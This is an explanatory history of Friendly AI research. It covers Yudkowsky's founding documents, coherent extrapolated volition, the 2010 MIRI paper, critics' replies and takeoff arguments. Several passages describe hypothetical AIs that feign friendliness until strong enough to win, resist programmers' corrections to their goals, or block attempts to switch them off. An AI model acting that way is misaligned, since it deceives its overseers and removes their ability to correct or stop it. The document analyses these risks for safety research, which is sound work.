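# Friendly AI research and whether it should come before advanced AI

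## What Friendly AI and narrow AI mean, and what the dispute over order was about

Friendly AI is an artificial general intelligence whose goals benefit humanity and stay beneficial as the system rewrites itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, brought the term into use around 2001 through the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit he founded in 2000 that was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Friendly AI research was the attempt to work out how to build such a system. Some of those involved also believed that researchers had to solve this problem before anyone built a general AI, because afterwards would be too late. Others thought the danger was real but the proposed order was unworkable, and most people working in AI at the time paid the question little attention.

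### The basic terms

A narrow AI works in one domain or a few. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, could do nothing else. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) still classed every existing system as narrow, with Atari games, board games and driving as example domains. It also treated narrowness as a matter of degree. Driving is a more general task than chess, and AlphaZero had by then reached the top level in several board games.

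Artificial general intelligence (AGI) equals or exceeds humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks. A single system that could play chess, manage a city's traffic and design its own successor would qualify. The ability to design a successor matters most for the dispute over whether Friendly AI research should come before advanced AI.

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) originally defined Friendly AI by its behaviour. He applied the term to actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, in any AI advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. "Friendly" does not mean pleasant in manner, and it does not require a copy of the human instinct for friendship. His example is a traffic controller on an imaginary planet where two factions are in a violent political dispute over whether to drive on the left or the right. Both want fewer accidents and disagree only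 about which side is safer. A perfectly Friendly controller sends the cars to whichever side is in fact safer, even if its programmers belonged to the wrong faction. Yudkowsky also ruled out any safeguard that depends on the AI remaining unintelligent or believing something false, because such a safeguard fails once the AI improves.

By 2010 the emphasis had moved from an AI's behaviour to its motives. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) described Friendly AI as AI with "benevolent motivations that are reliably stable under self-improvement". Nobody can tell by inspecting Deep Blue that it will beat Kasparov, the paper reasoned, but an inspection might well reveal that it looks for winning positions. It therefore seemed more feasible to guarantee an AI's aims than its results. To explain why those aims would be stable,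 the paper compared the AI to Gandhi, who does not want to kill people and so would refuse a pill that would make him want to. An AI that prefers to be Friendly, and can foresee the effects of its own rewrites, should likewise refuse to edit that preference away. By the same reasoning, however, an AI with bad goals would guard them just as carefully. Yudkowsky's best-known answer to the separate question of which goals would be good was coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that an AI act on what humanity would want if it knew more and reflected further.

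Alignment is the later and now usual name for the problem of making an AI's goals and behaviour match what people intend or value. In a standard story of misalignment, which Yudkowsky discussed in 2001, an AI is asked to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, and converts the solar system into computing hardware to do it, killing everyone. The AI does what it was asked to do but defeats its makers' purpose. He observed that the story only works because every listener already knows this outcome is wrong, and the difficulty is getting that knowledge into the machine.

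The change of name began in 2014, though recollections of who started it differ slightly. In *When was the term AI alignment coined*, a thread on LessWrong, a web forum that hosted much of this debate, one contributor traces MIRI's use of "alignment" to its research agenda of that year, "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests". Rob Bensinger of MIRI recalls in the same thread that the computer scientist Stuart Russell suggested the term to the institute. Another contributor asked Russell at a public event, and he denied having coined it. Both may be right, since Russell could have suggested the term without inventing it. MIRI dropped "value" from the longer phrase "value alignment" because it regarded learning human values as only part of the problem. The post *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety* dates the term's real spread to 2018, when a research newsletter and then a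 dedicated forum adopted it. Usage has kept changing. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, a researcher reports hearing another say that they "just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and adds that five years earlier the same person might have said the reverse.

Friendly AI was a more ambitious target than alignment. An AI that faithfully serves one owner is aligned with that owner, but whether it benefits humanity depends on who the owner is.

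### The intelligence explosion

Timing seemed urgent because of an idea from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966, often dated 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. Good defined this as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, in a passage quoted on organism.earth. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design a better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave humans far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. That condition appears in an extract on Bookmate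 but not in the shorter organism.earth quotation. Good did not specify in that sentence who would make the machine docile, or when.

Good's reasoning shows that each improvement in an AI could lead to further improvement, but not that the gains would grow without limit. Suppose that a first round of self-improvement adds 10 points of ability on some scale, and that each later round adds *r* times as much as the round before. If *r* is one half, the total gain never exceeds 20 points. If *r* is one or more, the total has no limit. Yudkowsky and colleagues noted that each improvement makes the AI a better researcher, but that the easiest improvements come first. They still expected a fast pace, for two reasons. They thought software was the bottleneck, so by the time somebody wrote the right program there might be a glut of hardware to run many fast copies of it. They also argued that humans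 are merely the first species able to build a technological civilisation, and possibly the least intelligent one that could. The extra hardware would give a single large boost, and the point about humans suggests that much greater intelligence is possible, but neither determines *r*.

Everitt and colleagues summarise objections to the idea of an intelligence explosion that the computer scientist Toby Walsh collected in 2016. One is that speed alone does not amount to greater intelligence, since a dog that thinks faster will still never beat a decent human at chess. Others are that self-improvement has no obvious reason to take off at the human level, and that its returns may diminish. Everitt and colleagues thought these points far from conclusive. They cited an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that an AGI might think up to a million times faster than a human, which would let it do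 more than a thousand years of mental work in a day. But they found little consensus on what would follow the creation of AGI. If the explosion is fast, everybody may have to live with the goals of the first self-improving system, so what people solve beforehand matters much more than it would if improvement were slow or stopped early and they had many chances to correct their mistakes.

### The parties

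Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute argued for Friendliness. Bostrom, who worked at Oxford, contributed the concept of existential risk, a risk that could annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He listed eleven sudden disasters of this kind in order of probability and ranked badly programmed superintelligence fourth.

Others in the dispute were trying to build AGI, including Ben Goertzel, chairman of the company Novamente and founder of a conference series on AGI. In Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, he debated Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute. They began by listing points of agreement, including that humanity was on a generally risky course. Goertzel had written an admiring endorsement for *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, as had K. Eric Drexler, known for his writing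 on nanotechnology. Both men later developed different ideas about how to proceed, so part of the dispute was between people who had admired the same document.

Researchers on narrow systems far outnumbered all of these, but few of them joined in. *Is AI scary?*, a 2013 blog post by Eyal Dechter, may give some idea why. Dechter was spending his days trying to get an AI algorithm to work when the philosopher Huw Price warned in the *New York Times* about machines smarter than people. Dechter replied that he was "not remotely worried about this". One researcher's post doesn't show how common this attitude was.

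### Five views about what should come first

People in this debate often argued past each other because "safety first" can mean at least five different things.

The claim that Friendly AI should come first can mean that nobody should build AGI until someone has solved friendliness. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea*, Goertzel (2010) attributed the prediction behind this demand to the Singularity Institute and rejected it. According to the copy of his post at IEET, a technology-ethics institute, the prediction is that anyone who builds advanced AGI is highly likely to bring about an involuntary end to the human race. Goertzel reconstructed the argument as follows. An AGI without a provably Friendly design will probably improve itself very suddenly (a "hard takeoff"). The result will probably be an arbitrary superhuman mind, and most possible minds do not fit complex and fragile human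 values well enough to keep humans around. He granted that the argument makes sense for anyone who accepts its premises, but he did not accept them.

Even someone who accepts them need not favour a ban, and the Institute's founding text argues against one. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had proposed in 2000 that "we" relinquish dangerous technologies. Yudkowsky answered that no such "we" existed. If most governments outlawed AI, he argued, computing power would keep growing until defiant states could build it, then smaller factions, and eventually a lone hacker in a basement. He wanted to see a test case, such as the worldwide abolition of nuclear weapons, before he would believe in relinquishment.

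In 2001 he proposed instead that a careful group solve the problem and build the first AGI itself. He reasoned that more computing power makes AI easier to build but does nothing obvious to make Friendliness easier. While computers are weak, only exceptionally able researchers could build an AI, and with luck they could handle Friendliness too. Once computers are powerful enough, any good programmer might be able to build an AI without making it Friendly. He therefore thought delay would make things worse and wanted Friendly AI to arrive soon after AI became feasible. The plan works only if the careful group finishes first, which he thought possible because he expected Friendliness to take at most a tenth as much programming effort as the rest of the AI. That estimate came from his own theory of how to achieve Friendliness, and if it was badly wrong, a careful group would lose to a careless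 one.

A much milder demand is that money and talent should shift so that safety work gains on capability work. Nobody would have to stop, and no single project would have to win. Yudkowsky recommended this approach in 2001, calling it "selective support", which meant choosing the technology that should come first and speeding it up. He pointed out that regulation achieves nothing until its supporters have enough political power, while support does some good from the start. By 2010 this was most of what the Institute publicly proposed. Yudkowsky and colleagues said their organisation was too small to do the necessary research and hoped to seed it elsewhere, in four areas: AI designs that keep their goals while modifying themselves, emulations of human brains, models of AI risk, and better institutions for handling such risks. The demand is easy to agree with, partly because it doesn't specify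 how far ahead safety work has to be when somebody is ready to build advanced AI.

Those who want to learn safety by building early systems in stages reject the idea that safety research should come first. They think nobody can work out on paper how to make an AGI safe, and that people will learn how by studying weak AGIs and then stronger ones. This view comes naturally to an AGI builder such as Goertzel, and the Institute conceded part of it. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that it would become easier to learn how to reduce the risks as advanced AI came closer. In 2001, Yudkowsky had designed a safeguard for primitive self-improving programs. A program that normally makes 1,000 improvements a day would stop improving itself and call its programmers once 50,000 had accumulated without review, and would shut down at 51,000. He called this a makeshift. The two sides disagree about how well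 lessons from early systems would apply to later ones. As the 2010 paper warned, an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence while it was weak. Good behaviour at every early stage would then be poor evidence of how it would behave at the next.

Finally, some would build limited AI first and use it to solve the problem. Drexler's work supports the first part of this plan. As Everitt and colleagues report his argument, specialised tools could do more and more of AI research until the whole process reached superhuman ability, without containing any agent that plans towards its own goals. Using those tools to make a general AI safe would be a further step, and the tools would have to be good enough for that research before they became dangerous. Bostrom doubted that people would stop at tools, since every task they hand over makes the AI more useful and competitors would be doing the same. A large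 enough collection of tools might also start to behave like an agent, even though no single part of it is one.

All five views concern general AI, so work on chess programs, search engines and medical diagnosis systems could continue, and most proponents of Friendly AI never asked for it to stop. Yudkowsky opposed slowing down computing relative to other technologies, and Yudkowsky and colleagues proposed no restriction on narrow AI in any of their four areas. However, the same 2010 paper lists better learning algorithms, enormous datasets and rising industry spending as advantages that earlier attempts at human-level AI had lacked, and narrow AI was producing most of these. Anyone who wanted AGI to wait therefore had some reason to be uneasy about narrow AI bringing it closer, even without asking anyone to give up that work.

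### Evidence about a machine that nobody has built

Everitt and colleagues justified early work on AGI safety by comparing it to requiring earthquake-safe buildings in cities where earthquakes are unlikely. The precaution may be sensible, but engineers have seen earthquakes, while researchers in 2018 could only guess at the technology an AGI would use. The evidence in this dispute is therefore indirect. Founding documents show what people hoped to achieve, but not whether they could achieve it. Theoretical arguments are only as good as their premises, though a formal model of a race between laboratories makes its assumptions explicit. The histories of organisations are evidence about people more than about machines, such as whether a group that promises to put safety first keeps its promise once rivals get close. Surveys record what researchers believe, and their predictions of when AGI will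 arrive have ranged from a few years to never. One good counterexample can refute a claim that a particular design is safe, but proving such a claim is far harder. Experiments and incidents involve machines that exist, but the people who wanted to learn in stages and those who wanted a solution in advance disagreed, among other things, about how much anyone could learn about an AGI from those machines.

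## The founding documents: what a Friendly AI was meant to achieve

The Singularity Institute published *Creating Friendly AI*, a nearly book-length design, in June 2001, when nobody had a machine on which to test its ideas. Yudkowsky admitted that he had chosen some of its numbers arbitrarily. The document is good evidence of what he wanted a Friendly AI to do and why he thought one was possible, but much weaker evidence that one would work.

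### An AI that wants to be Friendly

Yudkowsky thought that adding unbreakable rules to an AI's goals, as in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, could not make the AI safe if it could rewrite its own code. To such an AI, a rule in the code is only a record that some programmer once wanted it there. He used the example of a craving for ice cream. If typing "you should crave ice cream" at the console would give the AI no reason to eat any, then writing the craving into the code won't work either, because the AI can read that line, find nothing in its goals to support it, and delete it. The AI would also delete a rule against harming people unless its own goals gave it a reason to keep the rule.

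He therefore made friendliness the source of all the AI's other goals. In his scheme, an AI values a "supergoal" for its own sake and a "subgoal" only because it predicts that the subgoal will lead to a supergoal. Each step towards a supergoal gets its value from the step it is predicted to lead to. If an action is worth 14.81 on some scale, and an event has an 83% chance of leading to that action, the event is worth 12.29. If the AI then learns that the event won't lead to the action, the event loses that value.

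Friendliness was to be the only supergoal. The AI would improve itself because a better AI could do more good, and it would carry out users' requests because doing so usually helps them. It would assign no value to a plan that hurts people, so it would not need a prohibition to reject one.

This made shortcuts dangerous. Programmers might want a young AI to spend its time improving itself instead of helping whoever is nearby, and the easy way to get that is to make self-improvement a goal in its own right. The AI would then have a reason to improve itself even when doing so hurt people. Yudkowsky told programmers to work out why they wanted self-improvement and give the AI that reason instead.

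He also thought the design would avoid the fairy-tale problem of a genie who grants a wish literally and ruins the person who made it. People who decide to cross the street don't worry that they will end up paving it over, because the same mind forms the wish and interprets it. Yudkowsky wanted to put whatever produces human wishes into the AI, so that it would generate the same wishes itself. This removes the genie problem but leaves the harder problem from the story of the Riemann Hypothesis, how to get human judgement into a machine.

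### Goals that the AI can be wrong about

An AI that sincerely pursues the wrong goal is no safer than a hostile one, and it has a motive to keep that goal. Suppose it has three supergoals and its programmers try to delete the third. The AI stops them because it predicts that its future self would otherwise work toward only two of its three current supergoals.

Yudkowsky answered that the AI should treat its description of friendliness as a set of guesses about something outside itself, never as correct by definition. A person's beliefs about the sky are likewise guesses about the real sky. He called this approach "external reference semantics". What the programmers tell the AI then counts as evidence about friendliness, and the AI can revise a mistaken goal much as it would a mistaken belief.

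Here is how that might go, with an invented case and Yudkowsky's numbers. An AI that helps run a hospital believes that hiding bad test results from patients is Friendly, because patients who hear good news are happier. It is 90% sure. It also has beliefs about how its programmers would react, which are easiest to see as counts over 100,000 possible worlds:

| | Programmers call it Friendly | Programmers call it unFriendly | Programmers say nothing |
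|---|---|---|---|
| Worlds where hiding results is Friendly | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 |
| Worlds where it is not | 100 | 9,000 | 900 |

Then a programmer types that hiding results is unFriendly. Only 9,009 of the worlds fit that message, and the practice is Friendly in only 9 of them, so the AI's confidence falls from 90% to 0.1%. The AI valued hiding results only as a way of being Friendly, so it drops the practice.

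If the programmers say nothing, however, the AI's confidence rises from 90% to about 95%, because it expects them to object to bad ideas. Yudkowsky noted this as an unintended effect. Programmers who fail to notice a mistake therefore make the AI more confident in the mistaken idea.

The correction also depends on how much the AI trusts the people correcting it. If it believed that programmers wrongly condemn one Friendly practice in five, the 9 in the table would become 18,000, and after hearing the objection the AI would still consider hiding results two-thirds likely to be Friendly. Yudkowsky knew that the AI would at first trust the programmers because they told it they were trustworthy, but he argued that it could check their statements. If one in five of the statements they label 99% certain turn out false, it will learn to read "99%" as 80%. He therefore told programmers never to exaggerate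 to the AI, even about something as important as not killing people, and never to lie to it, because discovering a single lie could make it doubt everything else they had taught it.

The AI has reason to listen to objections because its description of friendliness may be wrong. If a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the description, and the description has a 90% chance of being right, the plan has only an 81% chance of being Friendly. An AI that shuts its programmers out loses its best chance of finding any errors in the description.

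Uncertainty alone does not make an AI safe. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a story in which a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI decides to turn the universe into copies of him. In the first version, it rejects his protests because changing its goal would mean fewer copies. In the second, the programmers have patched it to want him to be satisfied with its goals, so it offers to rewire his brain until he is. In the third, it accepts the correction, but it has already turned the Midwest into copies of him. Only in the fourth does it stop to ask what he meant, because a ten-second delay would do little harm and a mistake could do a great deal. By then the programmers have given it rules of caution and tested its judgement in simulations, so much of its safety comes from training rather than from uncertainty.

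An AI also has less reason to accept correction as it becomes more confident. Once it is almost certain what friendliness is, it gains almost nothing by letting people overrule it. Yudkowsky wanted this. His ideal AI would do the Friendly thing even if all its programmers had got it wrong. But this means people can correct the AI only for a limited time, and its idea of friendliness has to be right, or at least reliably improving, by the time that period ends.

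### Keeping the goals from being corrupted

An AI that can edit its own mind could also cheat. If it keeps its description of friendliness in a file and its goal is to achieve whatever the file describes, the easiest way to succeed is to replace the contents with something trivial to achieve. If its goal is the file's present contents, it has no reason to cheat, but it will also resist any attempt to fix errors. Yudkowsky wanted the goal to be the real thing that the file imperfectly describes. Editing the file would then bring the AI no closer to its goal, and it can still accept corrections.

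Yudkowsky also worried about accidents, such as a stray particle flipping a bit in memory or a programmer mistyping a line. His remedy was for the AI to see itself as the result of a chain of causes running from human intentions to its own code. Someone who means to type "friendly" and sees "frqendly" on the screen deletes the *q* because they didn't intend it. The AI should treat a flipped bit or a bug in the same way. A random change to its goals would corrupt it only if it also decided that the change was legitimate, which it would have no reason to do.

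He thought that if the programmers came to believe his whole theory was mistaken, the AI should be able to agree and rebuild itself as they should have built it. He concluded that such an AI could handle any moral problem a human could, though he called this conclusion "very tentative".

The weak point is that the AI checks for damage with a mind that may itself be damaged. Yudkowsky relied on many principles that support one another, so that if one went wrong, the AI would use the others to detect the error. He granted that this is circular, since the goal system as a whole evaluates its own parts. The arrangement should work against a small fault, but it might not if the fault is in the AI's ability to tell errors from intentions.

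For that reason he also wanted outside safeguards, which the AI would help to build. One was a "flight recorder" that would save the AI's thoughts in human-readable form to storage the AI couldn't alter. He expected the AI to agree to it, because any sensible judge would want precautions around a new and untested AI, and an AI that wasn't biased in its own favour should reach the same conclusion about itself. It should even accept a recorder that would catch it hiding things for good reasons, because an AI that thinks it has good reasons to hide something has probably gone wrong. The simple version of the recorder works only if it records the intention to hide something before the hiding starts and a person recognises that intention, but Yudkowsky thought it was better than nothing.

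### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2001 Yudkowsky briefly summarized friendliness for people as the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion and stupidity, but he did not think an AI could use this summary. He hoped to base friendliness on what nearly all humans share and to leave out the programmers' personal opinions. In 2004 he made a more definite proposal.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with a man called Fred who wants a diamond. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision but wouldn't help him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was. He proposed an AI that would work out something similar for all of humanity, by modelling people's minds and predicting what they would wish for if they were improved in certain ways.

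The first improvement is knowing more, which settles the question of the boxes. The second is thinking faster, which also covers thinking better. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes might find a much simpler way after another week's thought. The third is being more the people we wish we were. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and says Steve is a danger to others, but really he just hates him. Fred also believes hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Extrapolating that hope removes the wish to kill. Finally, the AI should imagine people growing up further together, because people improve partly through one another and nobody's views should come from a lifetime of isolation.

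Even the choice of improvements was provisional. The AI was to consider which of people's desires they would want it to count, and it could replace the whole procedure if they would want that.

"Coherent" means that many people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly and clearly, with no strong disagreement opposing them. This differs from a majority vote, because a weak and confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. Yudkowsky also wanted it to be easier to block something than to bring it about. In his example, our far-future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but a fairly good reason to stop anyone from destroying it all.

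When people's wishes conflict, the AI does not choose between them, and it leaves options open where humanity hasn't yet made up its mind. If the predictions become too chaotic, a young AI should call a programmer or shut itself down safely. It must be able to reach the answer "Humanity doesn't want anything in particular." The programmers might reasonably try working things out in one other order, but if that fails too, they should not force a result.

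Yudkowsky expected more agreement than one would expect from the news, because many disputes rest on mistakes of fact that better knowledge would remove. He also argued that hatreds cancel out while goodwill adds up. Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis want opposite things, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King wished everybody well, so their wishes are compatible. This argument doesn't cover people who wish everybody well but disagree about what that requires, as a devout missionary and a committed atheist might.

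To explain why everyone should count, he asked what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and honestly wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. He would not want them to write in their own morality, and they would say the same to him. The only advice both sides could accept was to consult all of humanity, so he proposed to follow it himself. The argument gives people who fear they may be wrong a reason to consult everyone, but it gives no reason to people who are sure they are right or who simply want to rule the world.

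Yudkowsky declared the essay obsolete two days after writing it, and said he might scrap the idea entirely in 2005. He had confused the question of how an AI should begin with the question of what sort of world people would like to live in. He decided that his rules about coherence belonged mostly to the second question, because requiring near-agreement at the start might leave humanity stuck with the programmers' first attempt. The essay's treatment of conflict, the part many readers would most want settled, is therefore less settled than a first reading suggests.

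He also worried that if only 20% of people turned out to be kind even after extrapolation, the other 80% might permit anyone with a computer to create conscious beings and torture them, since this wouldn't harm the majority. A strongly opposed 20% might have blocked this under the original coherence rule, but he had just demoted that rule, and he called the outcome "a real possibility". He still refused to prevent it by building in a list of rights. He said that if he wrote down ten, he would get at least three wrong, and that any such list would amount to the programmers taking over the world. The most he would allow was a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted result and could say only yes or no. He wasn't sure that even this was a good idea, since Americans in 1800 would have been appalled by much of America in 2000.

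A further, practical difficulty is that predicting what a person would think after years of reflection might require a simulation so detailed that it is itself a person. Yudkowsky thought a rough forecast for all of humanity might need less detail than one for an individual, but he did not claim to have solved the problem.

### Five ideas from 2010

By 2010 the Institute could state its case for Friendly AI in a few paragraphs. Yudkowsky and colleagues kept most of the 2001 aims but dropped nearly all of the mechanisms proposed for achieving them. The argument rests on five ideas.

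The first, illustrated by the comparison with Deep Blue, is that builders may be able to guarantee an AI's aims but not its results. The authors added that a computer chip is almost perfectly predictable, so people can reason about what code will do on it with a confidence they could never have about the outside world. An AI can learn from a failed tactic and try again, but it may not get a second chance after a bad change to its own goals. It might have to make a million changes to its code without a single catastrophe, and even a tiny risk per change would add up.

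The second is that goals can survive self-modification, as the story of Gandhi and the pill was meant to show. The authors concluded that the task is to find, among all possible minds, one that prefers to be Friendly, rather than to add a conscience that holds back what an AI really wants. But Gandhi refuses the pill because he knows what it does, and he would take it if he were told it was for headaches. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in meeting their condition that the AI can foresee the effects of its own rewrites.

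The third idea is that human values are extremely complicated, and that people can't see how complicated by looking inward. In the 2004 essay, Yudkowsky imagined giving an AI ten commandments when human psychology contains hundreds of drives. Even if the AI acquired all ten perfectly, it would ignore the other drives. It might keep everybody safe but take away their freedom, because freedom wasn't on the list. A human student can fill in what a moral rule leaves out because the student already shares most of the teacher's feelings, but an AI would have no such background unless somebody supplied it.

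The fourth idea is therefore that an AI should learn values from people. Yudkowsky and colleagues suggested that it could watch people, ask them questions or scan their brains. This answers the objection that nobody can write the values down. But an AI could learn what people want without wanting it too. The same distinction matters for language models, which learn a great deal about human values from text.

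The last idea is that an AI's values must leave room for moral progress. An AI built in 1800 with the accepted values of its day might now be fighting to bring back slavery. Most random changes to its values would be even worse, so it needs a way to tell which changes are improvements. The authors offered a short version of the 2004 proposal for this purpose and linked it to the philosopher John Rawls's "reflective equilibrium", in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit.

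### What success was supposed to bring

Yudkowsky and colleagues hoped that an AI smarter than humans could help eradicate diseases, avert the long-term risk of nuclear war and let people live richer lives. They also expected these benefits to tempt countries into breaking any global ban on such AI.

In 2001 Yudkowsky had hoped for much more, including endless life and continual growth for everyone who wanted them. He also expected a Friendly AI to protect people from other AIs. Even if most superintelligences were good and each had its own territory, people who kept building them would eventually build an aggressor. Strong defences would not solve this, because a cruel ruler could shelter behind them and torture the minds inside.

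He thought the likely answer was a "Sysop", a single AI that would act as a kind of operating system for the solar system and leave people alone unless they tried to harm somebody. Programmers were not to build this in as a goal. The AI would choose it only if the facts supported it, and would choose several independent civilisations instead if a single ruler turned out to be more dangerous.

An AI that can protect people by stopping every hostile AI in the solar system can also stop every human attempt to switch it off, so if its goals are slightly wrong, nobody can correct them.

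### Whether friendliness can be defined, proved or achieved

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, argued in 2006 that nobody could prove a very powerful AI to be friendly. He drew on limits logicians have found on what anyone can prove about complicated programs. Yudkowsky replied to arguments of this kind that the limits apply to programs in general, while engineers may choose a program they can understand. No general method can determine for every program whether it multiplies numbers correctly, but a programmer can write a particular multiplication program and prove that it works.

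In the 2010 paper, Yudkowsky and colleagues also sought a weaker proof than the one Legg argued against. They wanted to prove something about the AI's motives and accepted that no one can prove how events will turn out. They pointed to Gödel machines, theoretical programs that rewrite themselves only after proving that the change is an improvement. These are toy systems, and their proofs depend on assumptions that may not hold in the real world. The reply therefore shows that Legg's argument isn't conclusive, but it doesn't show that a proof is within reach for an AI anyone would want to build.

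A proof that an AI pursues a formally stated goal would be of little use if the statement left out most of what people care about. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, complained that the Institute's account of friendliness was too vague and relied on programmers' good intentions rather than the public regulation he wanted. He proposed building machines that learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and to value it above all else.

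Yudkowsky thought ideas of this kind were deadly. He wrote that an AI trained to make humans smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard answered that any machine clever enough to be dangerous could tell a smiley face from a happy person. That is surely right, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because the AI might know the difference and still have goals that the smiley faces satisfy, if nothing in its training had separated the two.

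Hibbard had the stronger argument about vagueness. The 2004 essay describes what the extrapolation should take into account, but it says only that the AI does "something complicated" to turn knowledge of Fred's brain into Fred's volition. Yudkowsky warned readers that the essay set out what he wanted, not how to do it.

Hugo de Garis, who used artificial evolution to build neural networks, doubted that friendliness was possible. He expected machines far more intelligent than people to be too complex to predict, and he thought that even a cosmic ray could change one for the worse. Yudkowsky's design addresses the cosmic ray, since an AI that recognises a flipped bit as an accident has no reason to adopt it as a goal. The two men disagreed less about complexity, as Yudkowsky listed evolved, self-modifying systems among the easier ways to wipe out humanity. He concluded that people should build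 AI by methods they understand, while de Garis concluded that nobody could promise a friendly outcome. De Garis's pessimism becomes much harder to dismiss if the quickest way to general AI turns out to be through methods that nobody understands.

### From the whole future to a single task

Yudkowsky eventually gave up on coherent extrapolated volition as the goal for a first AI. In the 2010s he and MIRI turned to a more limited design, an AI that carries out particular tasks set by its operators, pursues no goals beyond them, and lets people stop or change it. They thought extrapolating humanity's wishes could wait for a later system, built with more time and better understanding.

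Yudkowsky hinted at this in 2004, when he wrote that humanity might want only "emergency first aid" and a breathing space in which to grow up. The limited design goes further because it doesn't require the first AI to work out what humanity wants. An AI that develops a vaccine needs to know which side effects matter, but it doesn't need a theory of moral progress.

It also brings back the idea of control, although Yudkowsky wrote in 2001 that anyone who thought in terms of "controlling" an AI should lose their licence to work on friendliness. A limited AI has to be controllable because its goals don't contain enough of human values for anyone to trust it on its own. It must finish its task without gathering more power than the task needs, and it must allow itself to be switched off even when that means failing. A self-modifying AI might remove these restraints, so builders still have to give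 it the goal of keeping them.

Using the limited design to develop a vaccine would leave other people free to build a dangerous AI the following year. The design could replace the protection that the Sysop had promised only if its operators gave it a task large enough to prevent that. The operators would then hold enormous power, and whether humanity benefited would depend on them, which was the problem that extrapolating everybody's wishes had been meant to avoid.

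## Arguments from theory for solving friendliness first, and the replies

Yudkowsky thought people had to know how to build their intended AI safely before they built any general AI, whether they wanted one that protects the whole solar system or one that develops a vaccine and stops. Yudkowsky (2006) made his fullest case for this order in a draft chapter for a book on global catastrophes. Oxford University Press published the chapter as *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008).

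The case for solving friendliness first has five premises. Most of the goals an AI might have would bring it into conflict with people over resources. An AI that can improve itself may do so faster than people can make safeguards. Nobody can add safety to a finished design. The research takes many years, as does training people to do it. Finally, the first AI to pass some critical level may settle the outcome for everyone. The first premise is the reason to think AI is dangerous at all, and the other four are reasons to think people can't wait until the danger appears to deal with it.

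### Competition for resources

An AI with almost any goal can achieve more of it with more energy, matter and computing power. People need those things too and may want to switch the AI off, so it has a reason to push them aside unless its goals give some weight to people. Yudkowsky's usual example is a "paperclip maximizer", an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. In a 2016 exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan on Econlib, he wrote that it doesn't hate anybody, but people's bodies contain atoms that it could make into paperclips. He expected such an AI to gain control of resources and to keep its programmers convinced that it was friendly until it was almost sure of winning. Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

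The claim that most goals are dangerous is based on the variety of possible minds. Yudkowsky pictured a map of every mind that could exist, with all of humanity in one tiny circle, and wrote that two AI designs might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia. This is a reason not to assume that an AI will share human feelings. But programmers don't choose a mind at random, so the variety of possible minds doesn't show that the AI they build is likely to be hostile. Yudkowsky himself warned against inferring what an AI will do from what it could do. His example was that a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, which is no reason to expect that it will. He applied the same warning to predictions that AI will wipe out humanity. The danger depends on how much harm an AI would do if its makers tried to give it good goals and narrowly missed.

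Goertzel thought an AGI with values close to ours might be good enough. In his "Scary Idea" essay on IEET, he found it plausible that a random mind would be unfriendly, though he wondered whether great intelligence brings a sense of connection with other beings. But he doubted that human values are fragile, because they have changed many times and taken many forms, and he expected them to keep changing alongside AGI. However, the people whose values changed kept the same basic drives. An ancient Roman and a modern Dane would disagree about slavery, but both would dislike pain and love their children. History is therefore poor evidence about a mind that lacks one of those drives.

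An AI with bad goals might do better by trading with people than by fighting them, at least while it needs them to run power stations and make computer chips. Conflict becomes deadly only if the AI grows powerful enough to do without people, so the danger depends heavily on how quickly that could happen.

### Sudden or gradual growth

Yudkowsky compared the start of self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The physicists piled up uranium and graphite layer by layer. Once each splitting atom set off, on average, slightly more than one other, the reaction could sustain itself and grow. Yudkowsky argued that steady research could similarly produce a sudden jump in an AI's ability. If each improvement leads to an average of 0.9994 further improvements, one improvement leads to fewer than 1,700 in total and the process dies out. If the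 average is 1.0006, the process can go on for ever.

Past that threshold, the speed of growth also depends on how long each round takes. At 1.0006, the number of improvements per round doubles about every 1,160 rounds. That takes 19 minutes if a round lasts a second, and 22 years if each round needs a week of experiments.

Yudkowsky expected the rounds to be short. Like Bostrom, he thought a mind could run a million times faster than a human one. He described how such a mind might obtain nanotechnology (machinery that builds things molecule by molecule) in about a week, though he stressed that this was only one imagined route. He also argued that a modest change in a brain can have enormous effects, since human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains.

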